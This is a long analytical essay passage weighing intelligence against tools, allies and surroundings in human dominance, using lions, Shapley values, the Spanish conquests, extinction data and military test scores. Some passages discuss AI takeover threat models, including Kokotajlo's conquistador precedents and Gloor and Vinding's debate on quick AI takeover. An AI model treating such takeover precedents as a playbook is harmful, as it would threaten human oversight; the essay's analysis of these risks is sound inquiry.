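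In a later study, *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (2023), Darimont and other researchers found that people use or trade nearly 15,000 vertebrate species, about a third of the total and up to 300 times as many as comparable predators. Many of these animals become pets or medicine rather than food. Lions stop hunting once they have eaten enough, but human demand has no such obvious limit.

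### The sound of people talking

Other animals recognize humans as predators. Zanette and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, placed cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park. When an animal came near, the loudspeakers played recordings of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or harmless birds.

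Across 19 species of mammals, animals were twice as likely to run when they heard people as when they heard lions, and they left the waterhole in 40% less time. In 95% of the species, including giraffes, leopards and rhinos, the animals ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. The park has one of the world's largest lion populations, so lions were a danger to most of these animals.

The animals seem to treat people themselves as the danger, whatever the people are carrying. They feared human voices more than gunshots or barking dogs, which they might have linked more directly with hunting. They also feared voices more than lion growls. A growl may not be the most frightening thing a lion can do, because lions usually hunt by surprise and a growl reveals where the lion is, but talking could reveal where a person is in the same way.

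An unarmed person on foot, even one facing an animal alone, therefore gets some protection from what armed people have done before. The animals can't tell whether a person they hear has a rifle, and they lose only a drink by running away from a harmless one. The person still isn't safe, because some lions attack people even if the fear is strong on average.

Elephants also ran from the human voices. They were less frightened by the lion growls, and one charged and smashed the equipment playing them.

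## Dividing the credit between minds, tools and surroundings

Other people's hunting protects an unarmed person, which fits Baumann's view that human power comes largely from billions of helpers, whom lions never had. Gloor had replied that lions could not have used the tools anyway. Gloor sees a gun as part of the surroundings, and thinks that a given amount of intelligence adds more power when the surroundings are full of useful tools.

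The two agree on nearly all the facts. Vinding disagrees more deeply, because he does not accept that minds and tools are different kinds of thing. He counts cognitive abilities as tools, along with DNA and everything it has built, and says the human brain is a necessary part of this set but insufficient for nearly all purposes. He thinks the brain's part in our rise was "quite a modest one relative to what it gets credit for". That assumes the brain's part has a definite size, which is not obvious.

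### A world full of tools made for lions

Gloor asked Baumann whether there could be a world full of tools made for lions, in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann thought such a world possible but not plausible. Vinding also thought it might be possible, and suggested that if lions had somehow had powerful armour, they might have killed people in high numbers rather than the other way around.

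Armour is a good example because the wearer doesn't have to understand it. A steel plate over a lion's ribs would stop a spear even if the lion knew nothing about steel. But someone has to aim a rifle, and someone setting a snare has to predict where an animal will walk. So Gloor is right about most of the weapons people have made, but Vinding is right that a tool need not demand much from its user.

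The harder problem for the lions is upkeep. Straps would break, and growing cubs would need new equipment. People would soon dig pits or put out poisoned meat, and the lions could not design a defense against either. They would need continued help from someone about as clever as the people opposing them. The thought experiment shows that a tool's user can do without intelligence, but only because its makers supply it.

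Animals have gone to war with human equipment. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico in 1519 brought horses and fierce dogs, and a horse carrying an armoured man with a lance was far more dangerous than a horse alone. But the riders decided where to go. Lions in armour would likewise have power only as long as their human suppliers wanted the same thing as the lions did. That could be enough to hold a valley, much as India's tigers survive under people's protection.

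Gloor had doubts about tools for less intelligent users because he thought the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of tools. Baumann was not sure about this, because intelligence also helps animals find mates and gain status, and elephants have larger brains than people but use tools for little more than scratching themselves with branches. Vinding replied that a mathematical genius with poor social skills and a charming person who can't do sums would need different apps, and that neither has the "inferior" mind.

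### Bricks and mortar

In the lion case, as with most weapons, mind and tool work only together. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper about genes and environment, explained why this makes credit hard to divide. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. The wall needs both, and there is no fact about how much of it is due to the mortar.

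The same problem appears with numbers. Here are some invented chances of beating a lion:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without human cognition | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With human cognition | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Cognition adds 0.05 for someone without tools and 0.85 for someone with them. Tools add nothing without cognition and 0.80 with it. We can correctly credit cognition with 0.85 or tools with 0.80, but the two figures sum to 1.65, while the whole improvement, from 0.05 to 0.90, is only 0.85. The sum is too large because both figures include the 0.80 that requires cognition and tools together.

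The mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented a well-known way to divide such a gain. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes contributors joining a team in random order, where each is credited with the average of what it adds on joining. If cognition joins first, it adds 0.05 and tools then add 0.80. If tools join first, they add nothing and cognition then adds 0.85. The average is (0.05 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.45 for cognition and (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40 for tools.

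*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) sets out four conditions, and this is the only method that meets all of them. The credits must add up to the whole gain. A contributor that never adds anything gets nothing, and two contributors that always add the same amount get the same credit. If two games are added together, so are their credits. These conditions are reasonable, but they are conditions of fairness. The method splits the joint 0.80 equally because neither side has a better claim to it, so the split is not evidence that minds produce half of the gain.

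The answer also depends on which tools the person has. If they were armour that gave a 0.60 chance on its own, cognition's credit would fall to 0.175 and the armour's would rise to 0.675, even though a person with both would still have a 0.90 chance.

#### How the shares move

Scarcity also changes the credit. In Shapley's own example, some people own a left glove and others a right glove. A pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one owner of each kind, both get 50 cents. If one person has a right glove and eight have left gloves, the owner of the right glove gets 89 cents and each of the others gets just over one cent, though the right glove itself hasn't changed. Among people, human brains are as common as the left gloves, so when a village has only one rifle, the rifle seems to be what matters.

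Credit also depends on how finely we divide the causes. If we count the rifle and its cartridges separately, and neither is any use without the other, the joint 0.80 is split among three contributors instead of two. Cognition's credit falls from 0.45 to about 0.32, and the rifle and cartridges get about 0.27 each. If we instead split cognition into planning and learning, and assume that both are necessary, its total rises to about 0.58. The fight itself is the same in each case. This is a problem for Vinding's view that the brain's part is modest, because any single cause's share looks modest if the list is long enough. It is equally a problem for the view that the brain deserves most of the credit.

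Scientists often avoid the question by asking instead how much of the variation between individuals comes from each cause. Lewontin mainly argued that this does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on which individuals happen to be in the population. Suppose half of a population has human cognition, and tools are assigned at random. Cognition accounts for 84% of the variation in their chances against a lion if 90% have tools, but 13% if 10% do, even though the table of chances is the same in both cases. The philosopher Robert Northcott has extended Lewontin's critique and also considers this technique, analysis of variance, ill-suited to measuring the importance of causes.

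This explains how people can look at the same facts and disagree about intelligence. Both sides can be correct because they are answering different questions. Einstein and the experienced hunter both have human brains, so training and equipment seem to explain the whole difference between them. If the hunter is instead compared with a chimpanzee within reach of the same spears, the difference seems to come entirely from cognition.

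### When minds make the tools

So far the example treats tools as if, in Yudkowsky's phrase, they had grown on trees. Frye and colleagues faced a similar problem when explaining an AI model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary Shapley values gave a person's sex little credit. But sex also affects occupation and working hours, and when the researchers put it ahead of such factors, it got the most credit.

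Their method drops the condition that equal contributors get equal credit, and counts only some of the possible orders. One version puts root causes first. If cognition always leads to tools, anybody with cognition will soon have a 0.90 chance, so cognition gets the whole 0.85 and tools get nothing. The other puts immediate causes first. If nobody has tools without cognition, anybody with tools has a 0.90 chance, so tools get the whole 0.85. It can therefore be true of the same fight both that intelligence beat the lion and that weapons did.

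But cognition doesn't always lead to tools. Let q be the chance that it does. When cognition comes first, its share of the credit is 0.05 + 0.80q, and tools get the rest. If we average over both orders but still credit cognition with any tools it leads to, its share is 0.45 + 0.40q.

| Chance that cognition leads to tools | Credit if cognition comes first | Credit averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|
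| 0 | Cognition 0.05, tools 0.80 | Cognition 0.45, tools 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Cognition 0.45, tools 0.40 | Cognition 0.65, tools 0.20 |
| 1 | Cognition 0.85, tools 0 | Cognition 0.85, tools 0 |

The top row is surprising. Putting cognition first was meant to credit it as the source of tools, but doing so removes most of its credit if it never produces any tools. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises the root-cause method for this reason. In one of its examples, two factors share the credit equally, but adding a causal link of zero strength between them gives one factor all the credit. Averaging over both orders avoids this jump.

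The real dispute is therefore about q, which depends on whose cognition we mean. A person who lives near a gun shop can easily get a rifle, but only because other people invented, made and delivered it. For a castaway on an empty coast, q is close to zero, and even the Polar Inuit could not recreate their lost kayaks. If we mean the cognition of the whole species over 300,000 years, q turned out to be 1. But that took a great many people and a great deal of time, so we can't credit all of it to any one person's brain.

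It is also unclear whether cognition came first. Gloor himself thinks early culture favoured the evolution of better brains, and better throwing may have helped to supply the meat that fed them. Vinding says the causal relationships between our various tools are "far more mutual" than the usual story suggests. If minds and tools each helped to produce the other, there is no single correct order, and which one gets the credit depends on where the account starts.

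### Surroundings that reward intelligence

Gloor's more useful idea is to stop asking how much intelligence matters in general and ask where it matters most. Gloor proposed these features of surroundings in which a more intelligent competitor gains the biggest edge:

- Lawfulness, so that what worked yesterday works tomorrow.
- Complexity that is still predictable. Gloor was unsure about this one, and suggested that problems might need to be "just difficult enough".
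- Variation, with many different things to explore.
- Parts that earlier designers or natural selection have already shaped in ways that suit many goals, as a road or a knife does.
- Insights that carry over from one area to another, for example through a shared language or a programming language that works on many computers.
- Plenty of data.
- Room for improvement, so that there are still new things to discover and not just old tricks to polish.

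Gloor did not mean this list to be complete, and nobody seems to have tested it, but it fits the lion example fairly well. Open grassland is lawful and varied, but it has few ready-made parts and no written records, while a town has plenty of both. Parts and records are also the items on the list that mostly come from other people's work, so the list still includes Baumann's billions of helpers indirectly.

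Gloor offered a possible counterexample from poker. The best player's edge over the average player was probably smaller in 2017 than five years earlier, even though the software for studying the game had improved. Weaker players could learn from the same software and from teaching sites, and the game was closer to solved. Gloor answered that poker is a narrow game in which people have already made the easy discoveries, unlike the much broader task of gaining influence in the world.

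Vinding also objected to Gloor's conclusion that a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding argued that a more advanced society is also better equipped to resist. An AI would have to master more technology before it could win, and society would have learned more about the risks of technology and how to counter them.

Fights between humans and lions tell us little about this dispute, because lions never get better weapons, so every improvement in human weapons adds to the human advantage. When two people both have rifles, most of that gain cancels out, and intelligence can help only with what is left, such as choosing the ground or seeing the other person first. The smarter side's advantage could still be large. Better technology can increase it if only that side can use the technology well, or reduce it if everybody can, as with poker software. How fast the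 other side catches up therefore matters at least as much as how advanced the surroundings are.

### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Human conquests can show what happens when two sides have the same kind of brain but different equipment and experience. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru on 16 November 1532, seized him and massacred his guards.

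Nobody measured the innate ability of the Aztecs or the Spaniards, but there is no good reason to think that it differed. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, points to the Aztecs' accurate calendar, picture-books and poetry. She also argues that they never seriously took the Spaniards for gods. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, had the coast watched and had painters record the numbers of men, horses and boats. He received constant reports as the Spaniards marched inland.

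#### Steel, horses and ships

Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) says that Atahualpa's men outnumbered Pizarro's by 476 to one. Under Lanchester's square law, each Spaniard would have needed about 227,000 times the fighting ability of an Inca soldier just to draw, an advantage no sword could provide. Pizarro won by seizing Atahualpa, whom the army obeyed. The rest backed away, so he did not have to fight the whole army.

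Weapons still mattered a great deal in the fighting that did happen. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* says guns played only a minor role in Peru, where Pizarro had about a dozen and they were slow to load. Steel swords and lances did most of the killing. The Incas' blunt clubs could wound a Spaniard but rarely killed one in a steel helmet, and their quilted armour did not stop steel. Townsend says local archers in Mexico could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows.

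Historians disagree about how much horses mattered in the Spanish conquests. Matthew Restall thinks that foot soldiers with long steel swords mattered more than guns or cavalry, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, objects that this underrates the horse. Townsend's account supports the objection, since she says that three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout. The art historian Adam Herring, quoted by SMU, attributes the Incas' overconfidence to their not understanding what horses and metal weapons could do, which is a lack of experience rather than intelligence.

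Townsend considers ships more important than any weapon the Spaniards carried. In 1520 the Aztecs and their neighbours drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, killing between 400 and 600 of his men and at least a thousand of his local allies. Seven ships brought men and supplies that year and three more arrived early in 1521, while the Aztecs could not have sent anyone to Spain.

#### Allies and disease

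Most of the people who fought on Cortés's side were local warriors, whom the usual puzzle of how a few hundred men beat an empire leaves out. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, which makes the Spaniards roughly 1% of their own side, or less. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight histories, calls the usual puzzle misleading and describes how peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards for their own political ends.

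Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have lost without these allies, but thinks Spanish technology is why they kept them. Cortés burned villages that resisted, and the villagers could not stop him. After the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, many allies left. By Cortés's account, they came back once another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Townsend's explanation is plausible, though it relies heavily on Cortés, who had good reason to make himself look indispensable.

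Disease is the other large factor. Smallpox swept through Mexico between the Spaniards' expulsion and their return, and Peru was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. But smallpox also killed the Spaniards' allies. After objections from Matthew Barnett and other readers, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. The essay's third case gives some reason to doubt that disease was essential. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague or civil war, even though his enemies had more cannons in several battles. However, he was after ports, not whole empires, so his success does not show that Cortés could have succeeded without smallpox.

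#### Cunning or experience

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the Spanish conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. Kokotajlo guesses that experience also gave the Spaniards better strategy and diplomacy. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, whereas the Incas had never dealt with such invaders.

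The thought experiment doesn't isolate experience, because the 500 warriors would also have had no ships bringing more horses and powder. Restall is sceptical about cunning as well. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, he considers it a myth of the conquest that the Aztecs were duped, since they were accomplished diplomats themselves. But equally clever people can lack experience of conquering strangers overseas, so his argument doesn't rule out a milder version of Kokotajlo's guess. Atahualpa did let Pizarro come close enough to seize him.

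Restall also rejects the view that weapons explain everything. SuperSummary's guide to his book quotes him as offering five factors "in combination", starting with epidemic disease. Steel made the Spaniards worth having as allies, allies made it possible to besiege a city of 200,000, and ships kept both going. As with Lewontin's wall, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the conquest of Mexico was due to steel.

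How we divide the credit also depends on whether we count root causes or immediate ones. Jared Diamond, whose argument Townsend adopts, traces the Spaniards' technology back to farming. Eurasia had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that were worth farming early, but people in Mexico needed thousands of years to turn a wild grass with tiny seeds into maize. Settled farming led to larger populations and eventually to steel. If root causes count, Eurasia's crops deserve some of the credit for the conquest of Mexico. That is reasonable as long-term history, but knowing this would not have helped Moctezuma fight the Spaniards.

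Intelligence still mattered, because five hundred chimpanzees with the same swords and ships would have conquered nothing. But both sides were intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why one of them won.

The Aztecs and Incas also began to adopt their enemies' methods, which no lion could do. Aztec warriors used captured lances against the Spaniards, made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen, and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not aim at them. They captured a cannon but had neither the powder nor the skill to use it, so they sank it in the lake. The Incas had more time to adapt, and the archaeologist Alan Covey, whose book Dyck reviews, gives examples of them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could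 not retake his capital. As Vinding would expect, the Spaniards' opponents became better equipped, but not quickly enough to avoid defeat.

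## Whether cleverer species and cleverer individuals come out on top

Contests between species and between individuals can show how much a difference in intelligence matters, which the Spanish conquests can't. If intelligence brought dominance by itself, cleverer animals should usually get their way against less clever ones, and the cleverest chimpanzees and people should usually be in charge.

### Elephants and moths

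Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by Katja Grace and two other researchers, lists this among the objections to the view that humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities.

The example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to dominance, but it's a weak test because elephants and moths hardly ever compete for the same thing. An elephant gains nothing by driving moths out of a forest.

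Species that eat each other or compete for food are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Leopards eat chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are almost certainly cleverer. But *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hypothesis that dingoes outcompeted two marsupial predators, the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil, on mainland Australia partly because dingoes have larger brains. Dingoes also hunt in packs, so brain size isn't the only possible explanation.

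AI Impacts also lists the objection that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator is better at sums than any human, but calculators don't dominate humans. Anyone who thinks cognition leads to dominance therefore has to say which cognitive abilities they mean. For example, remembering where waterholes are may help an elephant survive a drought, but it doesn't help the elephant take land from a farmer.

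### Brain size and extinction

A species has to survive to dominate, though survival alone is not dominance. Biologists have therefore asked whether mammals with large brains for their body size are more likely to survive. Relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but researchers can measure it even in extinct animals.

Dembitzer and colleagues compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains don't fossilise, so the researchers used the volume inside the skull as a measure of brain size. Living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between orders (large groups such as carnivores or primates), and to 14% when they allowed for the whole family tree.

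The difference shrinks so much because many of the extinct animals came from a few small-brained groups, such as ground sloths, giant marsupials and glyptodonts (armadillo relatives that could weigh more than a tonne). These groups lived mostly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were severe, so they may have died out because of where they lived rather than their brain size. The 14% is the safest of the three figures because it comes from a comparison that accounts for how closely the species are related.

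Body size mattered much more. In a model that allowed for relatedness between species, body mass alone explained 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. Statistical tests clearly favoured including brain size, but a large brain evidently didn't save a very large animal. *Palaeoloxodon antiquus*, an 11-tonne elephant from one of the large-brained orders, died out, as the sloths did.

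Large brains seem to be a handicap among mammals alive today. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species, using the Red List of threatened species to score each from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered). They used path analysis, which compares different diagrams of what influences what, to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

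The researchers found that larger-brained species have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and that both go with a higher risk of extinction. Apart from this, brain size made no difference to that risk. The pattern was the same among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. Among primates, a larger brain went with a higher risk even after the researchers had allowed for slow breeding. González-Suárez told Inside Science that the team had expected that "other smart creatures would also be faring well".

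A large brain plausibly slows breeding, because brains use a lot of energy. A human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones.

The two studies are compatible because Dembitzer's team compared surviving species with extinct ones, while Gonzalez-Voyer's team compared only surviving species, some of which are now at risk. Work by the biologist Eric Abelson suggests that the effect of a large brain has changed over time. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Abelson studied 224 carnivore species over most of the past 40 million years and found that those with larger brains for their size were much less likely to die out, except among the largest tenth of species. But according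 to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, his earlier study of living mammals found that larger-brained species were more often endangered, and that small mammals with large brains fared worst.

Abelson thinks that human pressure now overwhelms any advantage a large brain gives. That can't be the whole explanation, because people probably caused many of the extinctions in Dembitzer's sample too, and large-brained species survived those more often. But the sample stops about 500 years ago, before most modern technology. One guess that fits both results is that learning quickly helped animals avoid people with spears but can't restore a forest cleared for farmland.

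Large brains also seem to be less of a disadvantage in species that share the work of raising young. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is why larger brains don't appear to raise extinction risk in birds. People share childcare too, which may partly explain how a slow-breeding, large-brained ape became so numerous. If so, human intelligence was an advantage partly because people helped raise each other's children.

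### Emus, rats and Stephen Hawking's cat

Some animals have survived determined human efforts to get rid of them. In the 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski criticised fears about very intelligent AI and used the best-known case to argue that even groups of people with modern technology can lose to less intelligent animals.

In 1932 about 20,000 emus came into wheat-growing country in Western Australia and ate and trampled the crops. Farmers who had fought in the First World War asked for machine guns. The government sent a major and two soldiers with two guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The emus split into small groups and ran. When more than 1,000 of them walked towards an ambush at a dam, the gun jammed after killing 12. The soldiers then mounted a gun on a truck, but it couldn't catch the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. After about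 five weeks, including a break, the major reported 986 kills, or about 5% of the emus.

The emus scattered simply by running from gunfire in all directions, which took no tactics, though Cegłowski jokes that they adopted guerrilla tactics and won. Their speed and toughness protected them, and the soldiers had brought a weapon designed for crowds. The army was also a poor choice for the job. Western Australia already paid bounties for dead emus, and people claimed 57,034 in six months of 1934, nearly 58 times the major's total. Farmers also put up fences. In Tasmania, emus had died out by about 1865 without the use of machine guns.

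People in mainland Australia could probably have wiped out the emu if they had wanted to badly enough, but the farmers wanted to protect their wheat, and a fence does that without killing emus. The 1932 campaign is good evidence that better weapons don't guarantee that three men will succeed in a particular month, but it gives little reason to think emus can hold their own against humans.

Rats are a harder case because people do want to be rid of them. People have cleared rats from a number of islands, but most large cities still have plenty. Rats breed quickly, live on what people throw away, and hide in places that are hard to reach with poison, so killing most of them achieves little unless people keep doing it. Rabbits in Australia survived shooting, the destruction of their burrows and a very long fence. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed most of them, but the survivors'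 descendants became more resistant to it. A species that breeds fast enough can evolve a defence without understanding the threat, and large brains seem to slow breeding.

Rats and rabbits persist at the edges of places that people control, but they don't dominate people.

Cegłowski's other example is an individual, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Cegłowski says that if Hawking wanted his cat to go into its carrier and the cat refused, he could do nothing, however well he understood cats. In a second version, Cegłowski imagines a burly Einstein as the owner. Einstein would have to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat "could do pretty well for itself".

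Like Vinding's head without arms or legs, Hawking needed some way of acting on the world. But he could speak through a computer, so he could have asked one of his carers to pick up the cat. Millions of people much less clever than Hawking get cats to the vet, usually with food or a towel. The cat resists as well as it does partly because its owner doesn't want to hurt it. After the struggle over the carrier, the owner still decides where the cat lives and whether it has kittens.

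Cegłowski also mentions a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate may have been able to achieve a great deal, but he didn't want to. Hawking had the opposite difficulty with the cat, because he wanted to act but was physically unable to. Either problem can leave a very intelligent person with little power, but helpers would solve only Hawking's.

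### Rank among chimpanzees

Chimpanzee males are a better test than elephants and moths because they want to dominate each other and spend years competing for rank. Jane Goodall's account of Mike, a male at Gombe who had ranked near the bottom, is the best-known case of a clever trick succeeding. Mike took empty metal paraffin cans from Goodall's camp and learned to keep up to three of them rolling and banging ahead of him as he charged at the other males, who got out of his way. He became dominant with the help of the cans and kept his position after Goodall's team had hidden them.

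Other males could have picked up the same cans, so Mike's advantage seems to have been seeing what they were good for and practising with them. But this is only one case, and it depended on objects that people had made and left lying around. The trick also worked because a male becomes dominant when the others give way to him, so he doesn't have to be able to beat them all, as long as they are unwilling to test him.

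Age, size and allies all affect a male chimpanzee's rank. Males usually rank highest in the prime of life, when they are strongest. Size helps, but the largest male doesn't always rank highest. Among Gombe's later leaders, Frodo was exceptionally heavy and ruled largely by attacking others, while Wilkie was small and spent a lot of time grooming them. Figan, another leader, relied on his brother Faben's support.

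A male chimpanzee needs some intelligence to gain allies, because he has to remember who helped him and judge whom to groom. We can mostly only guess how much it helps him to be cleverer than his rivals. Researchers can give captive chimpanzees cognitive tests, but it is much harder to test wild males and then see which ones rise in rank.

Skill in one area doesn't have to bring rank. Fongoli's most successful hunter, who ranked lowest among the adult males, caught 14 of the 99 animals Pruetz and colleagues recorded. Two males who had been dominant were also among the ten best hunters, but another dominant male caught prey only once. Dominant males can also take what others have caught, and they committed four of the five thefts the researchers saw. Hunting is a useful ability that seems to have little to do with who is in charge, though success also reflects practice and so isn't a test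 of intelligence.

### Test scores in combat

People are easier to test than chimpanzees, and armies have given cognitive tests to millions of recruits and then watched how they performed, often in teams of the same size with the same equipment. These studies come closer than most to showing what cognitive ability adds when everything else is equal.

A 2005 review by RAND, an American research organisation, describes several such studies. They use the AFQT, a test of verbal and mathematical skills that American recruits take. Results are grouped into categories from I at the top to V at the bottom. Scribner and colleagues (1986) used scores from tank crews' firing exercises. Replacing a tank commander in category IV (roughly the 10th to 30th percentile) with one in category IIIA (the 50th to 64th) raised performance by 20.3 percentage points. The same change in the gunner raised it by 34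 points.

Two later studies found similar differences. In one, three-person signal teams had to get a communication system working within a set time. In the other, operators of the Patriot air-defence system faced simulated attacks.

| AFQT category | Signal teams that succeeded | Patriot battle survival (out of 100) | Enemy aircraft shot down (out of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 89% | 68 | 53 |
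| II | 80% | 58 | 51 |
| IIIA | 63% | 46 | 48 |
| IIIB | 47% | 37 | 45 |
| IV | 29% | 26 | 42 |

These figures are predictions from statistical models that hold other factors constant, and the effects are large. For the Patriot operators, moving up one category was worth at least as much as another year of experience. In the signal teams, the average score predicted success better than the best or worst member's score, and each extra high scorer raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points.

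The tasks were technical, and launching a Patriot missile doesn't take strength, so they probably favour the kind of ability that the test measures. The results support Gloor's view that intelligence helps most in surroundings full of tools, but they don't show how well the same recruits would fight with clubs. RAND says the AFQT measures "innate ability", which is too strong, since schooling improves people's verbal and mathematical skills.

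Experience also makes a large difference. In exercises against expert pilots playing the enemy, a fighter pilot with 500 hours of flying had a 35% chance of scoring a kill and a 14% chance of being shot down. With 4,000 hours, the chances were 49% and 3%, so the ratio of kills to losses rose from 2.5 to about 16. Some of this difference must come from selection, because better pilots tend to stay in the service longer.

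Most of this research dates from the 1980s, and surprisingly little has followed. *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, a more recent review by Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek for the Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that researchers have not learned much about which personal attributes lead to superior military performance.

#### The Scottish soldiers who died

Cleverer soldiers may fight better and still be more likely to die. In 1932 almost every Scottish child born in 1921 took an intelligence test at school. Corley, Crang and Deary (2009) linked the results to army records from the Second World War. The 491 soldiers who died had an average childhood IQ of 100.8, compared with 97.4 for those who survived. The difference of 3.4 points is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but one might expect the survivors to have scored higher.

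In peacetime, people with higher intelligence test scores live longer. The Psychologist describes research in which women who scored 15 points lower than others at age 11 were 71% as likely to live to 76, and men were 83% as likely. The effect seemed to be smaller in men because those who died on active service in the war had high scores.

In Veterans for Common Sense's *Study Ties High IQ to High KIA Rate* (2009), Deary suggests that as warfare became more technical, "more skilled men were required at the front line". If so, men with higher scores died at a higher rate because the army was more likely to send them to the front. The study covered only the army, and the researchers wanted to see naval and air force records too.

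The result shows that the benefits of a soldier's intelligence can go to somebody else. If the tank studies are right, an army gains by putting its cleverer soldiers at the guns, though those soldiers might have been safer if they had failed the test. The result does not show that intelligence is a disadvantage in a fight, because a fair test would have to compare soldiers with different scores in the same positions.

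### Who runs large companies

People compete mostly for jobs, money and influence, and Sweden has unusually good data on who wins. Until recently, nearly every Swedish man took two days of military tests at about 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the results for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies.

The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored him on noncognitive ability, which included emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) compared with other men.

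| Trait at 18 | Share of men the median large-company chief executive exceeds | Weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

The 83rd percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 114, and about one man in six scores higher. Chief executives of large companies had slightly lower cognitive scores than doctors, lawyers and engineers, but higher noncognitive scores. Those who ran family firms they had founded or inherited scored about half a standard deviation lower on cognitive ability than chief executives of non-family firms, so family ties can be another route to the job. A centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

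Adams and colleagues describe such traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient. Among men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive, more than 100 times as many worked in lower management as ran large companies. That is partly because Sweden had very few large companies, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds that the traits don't matter much. Half of the chief executives of large companies were above the median by definition, compared with only 5% of all men. A man in that 5% was therefore about 19 times as likely as other men to run a large company, though his chance was still far below 1%.

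It is also too strong to call high scores on these traits necessary, because some chief executives scored below average on individual traits. The traits explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives receive.

A newer Swedish study of 59,000 men, by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), found that average cognitive ability rises with wages for most of the range but levels off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. This suggests that other things, such as luck, connections and ambition, decide who gets ahead at the very top.

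Initiative and charm come from the brain too, as Yudkowsky would point out, but emotional stability is not a cognitive ability in the sense used here. By that definition, intelligence does help people get to the top, but about half as much as the traits psychologists noticed in an interview.

The difference between an IQ of 114 and one of 100 is tiny compared with the difference in intelligence between a person and a lion, and we can't assume that the larger difference has a proportionally larger effect.

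### John von Neumann

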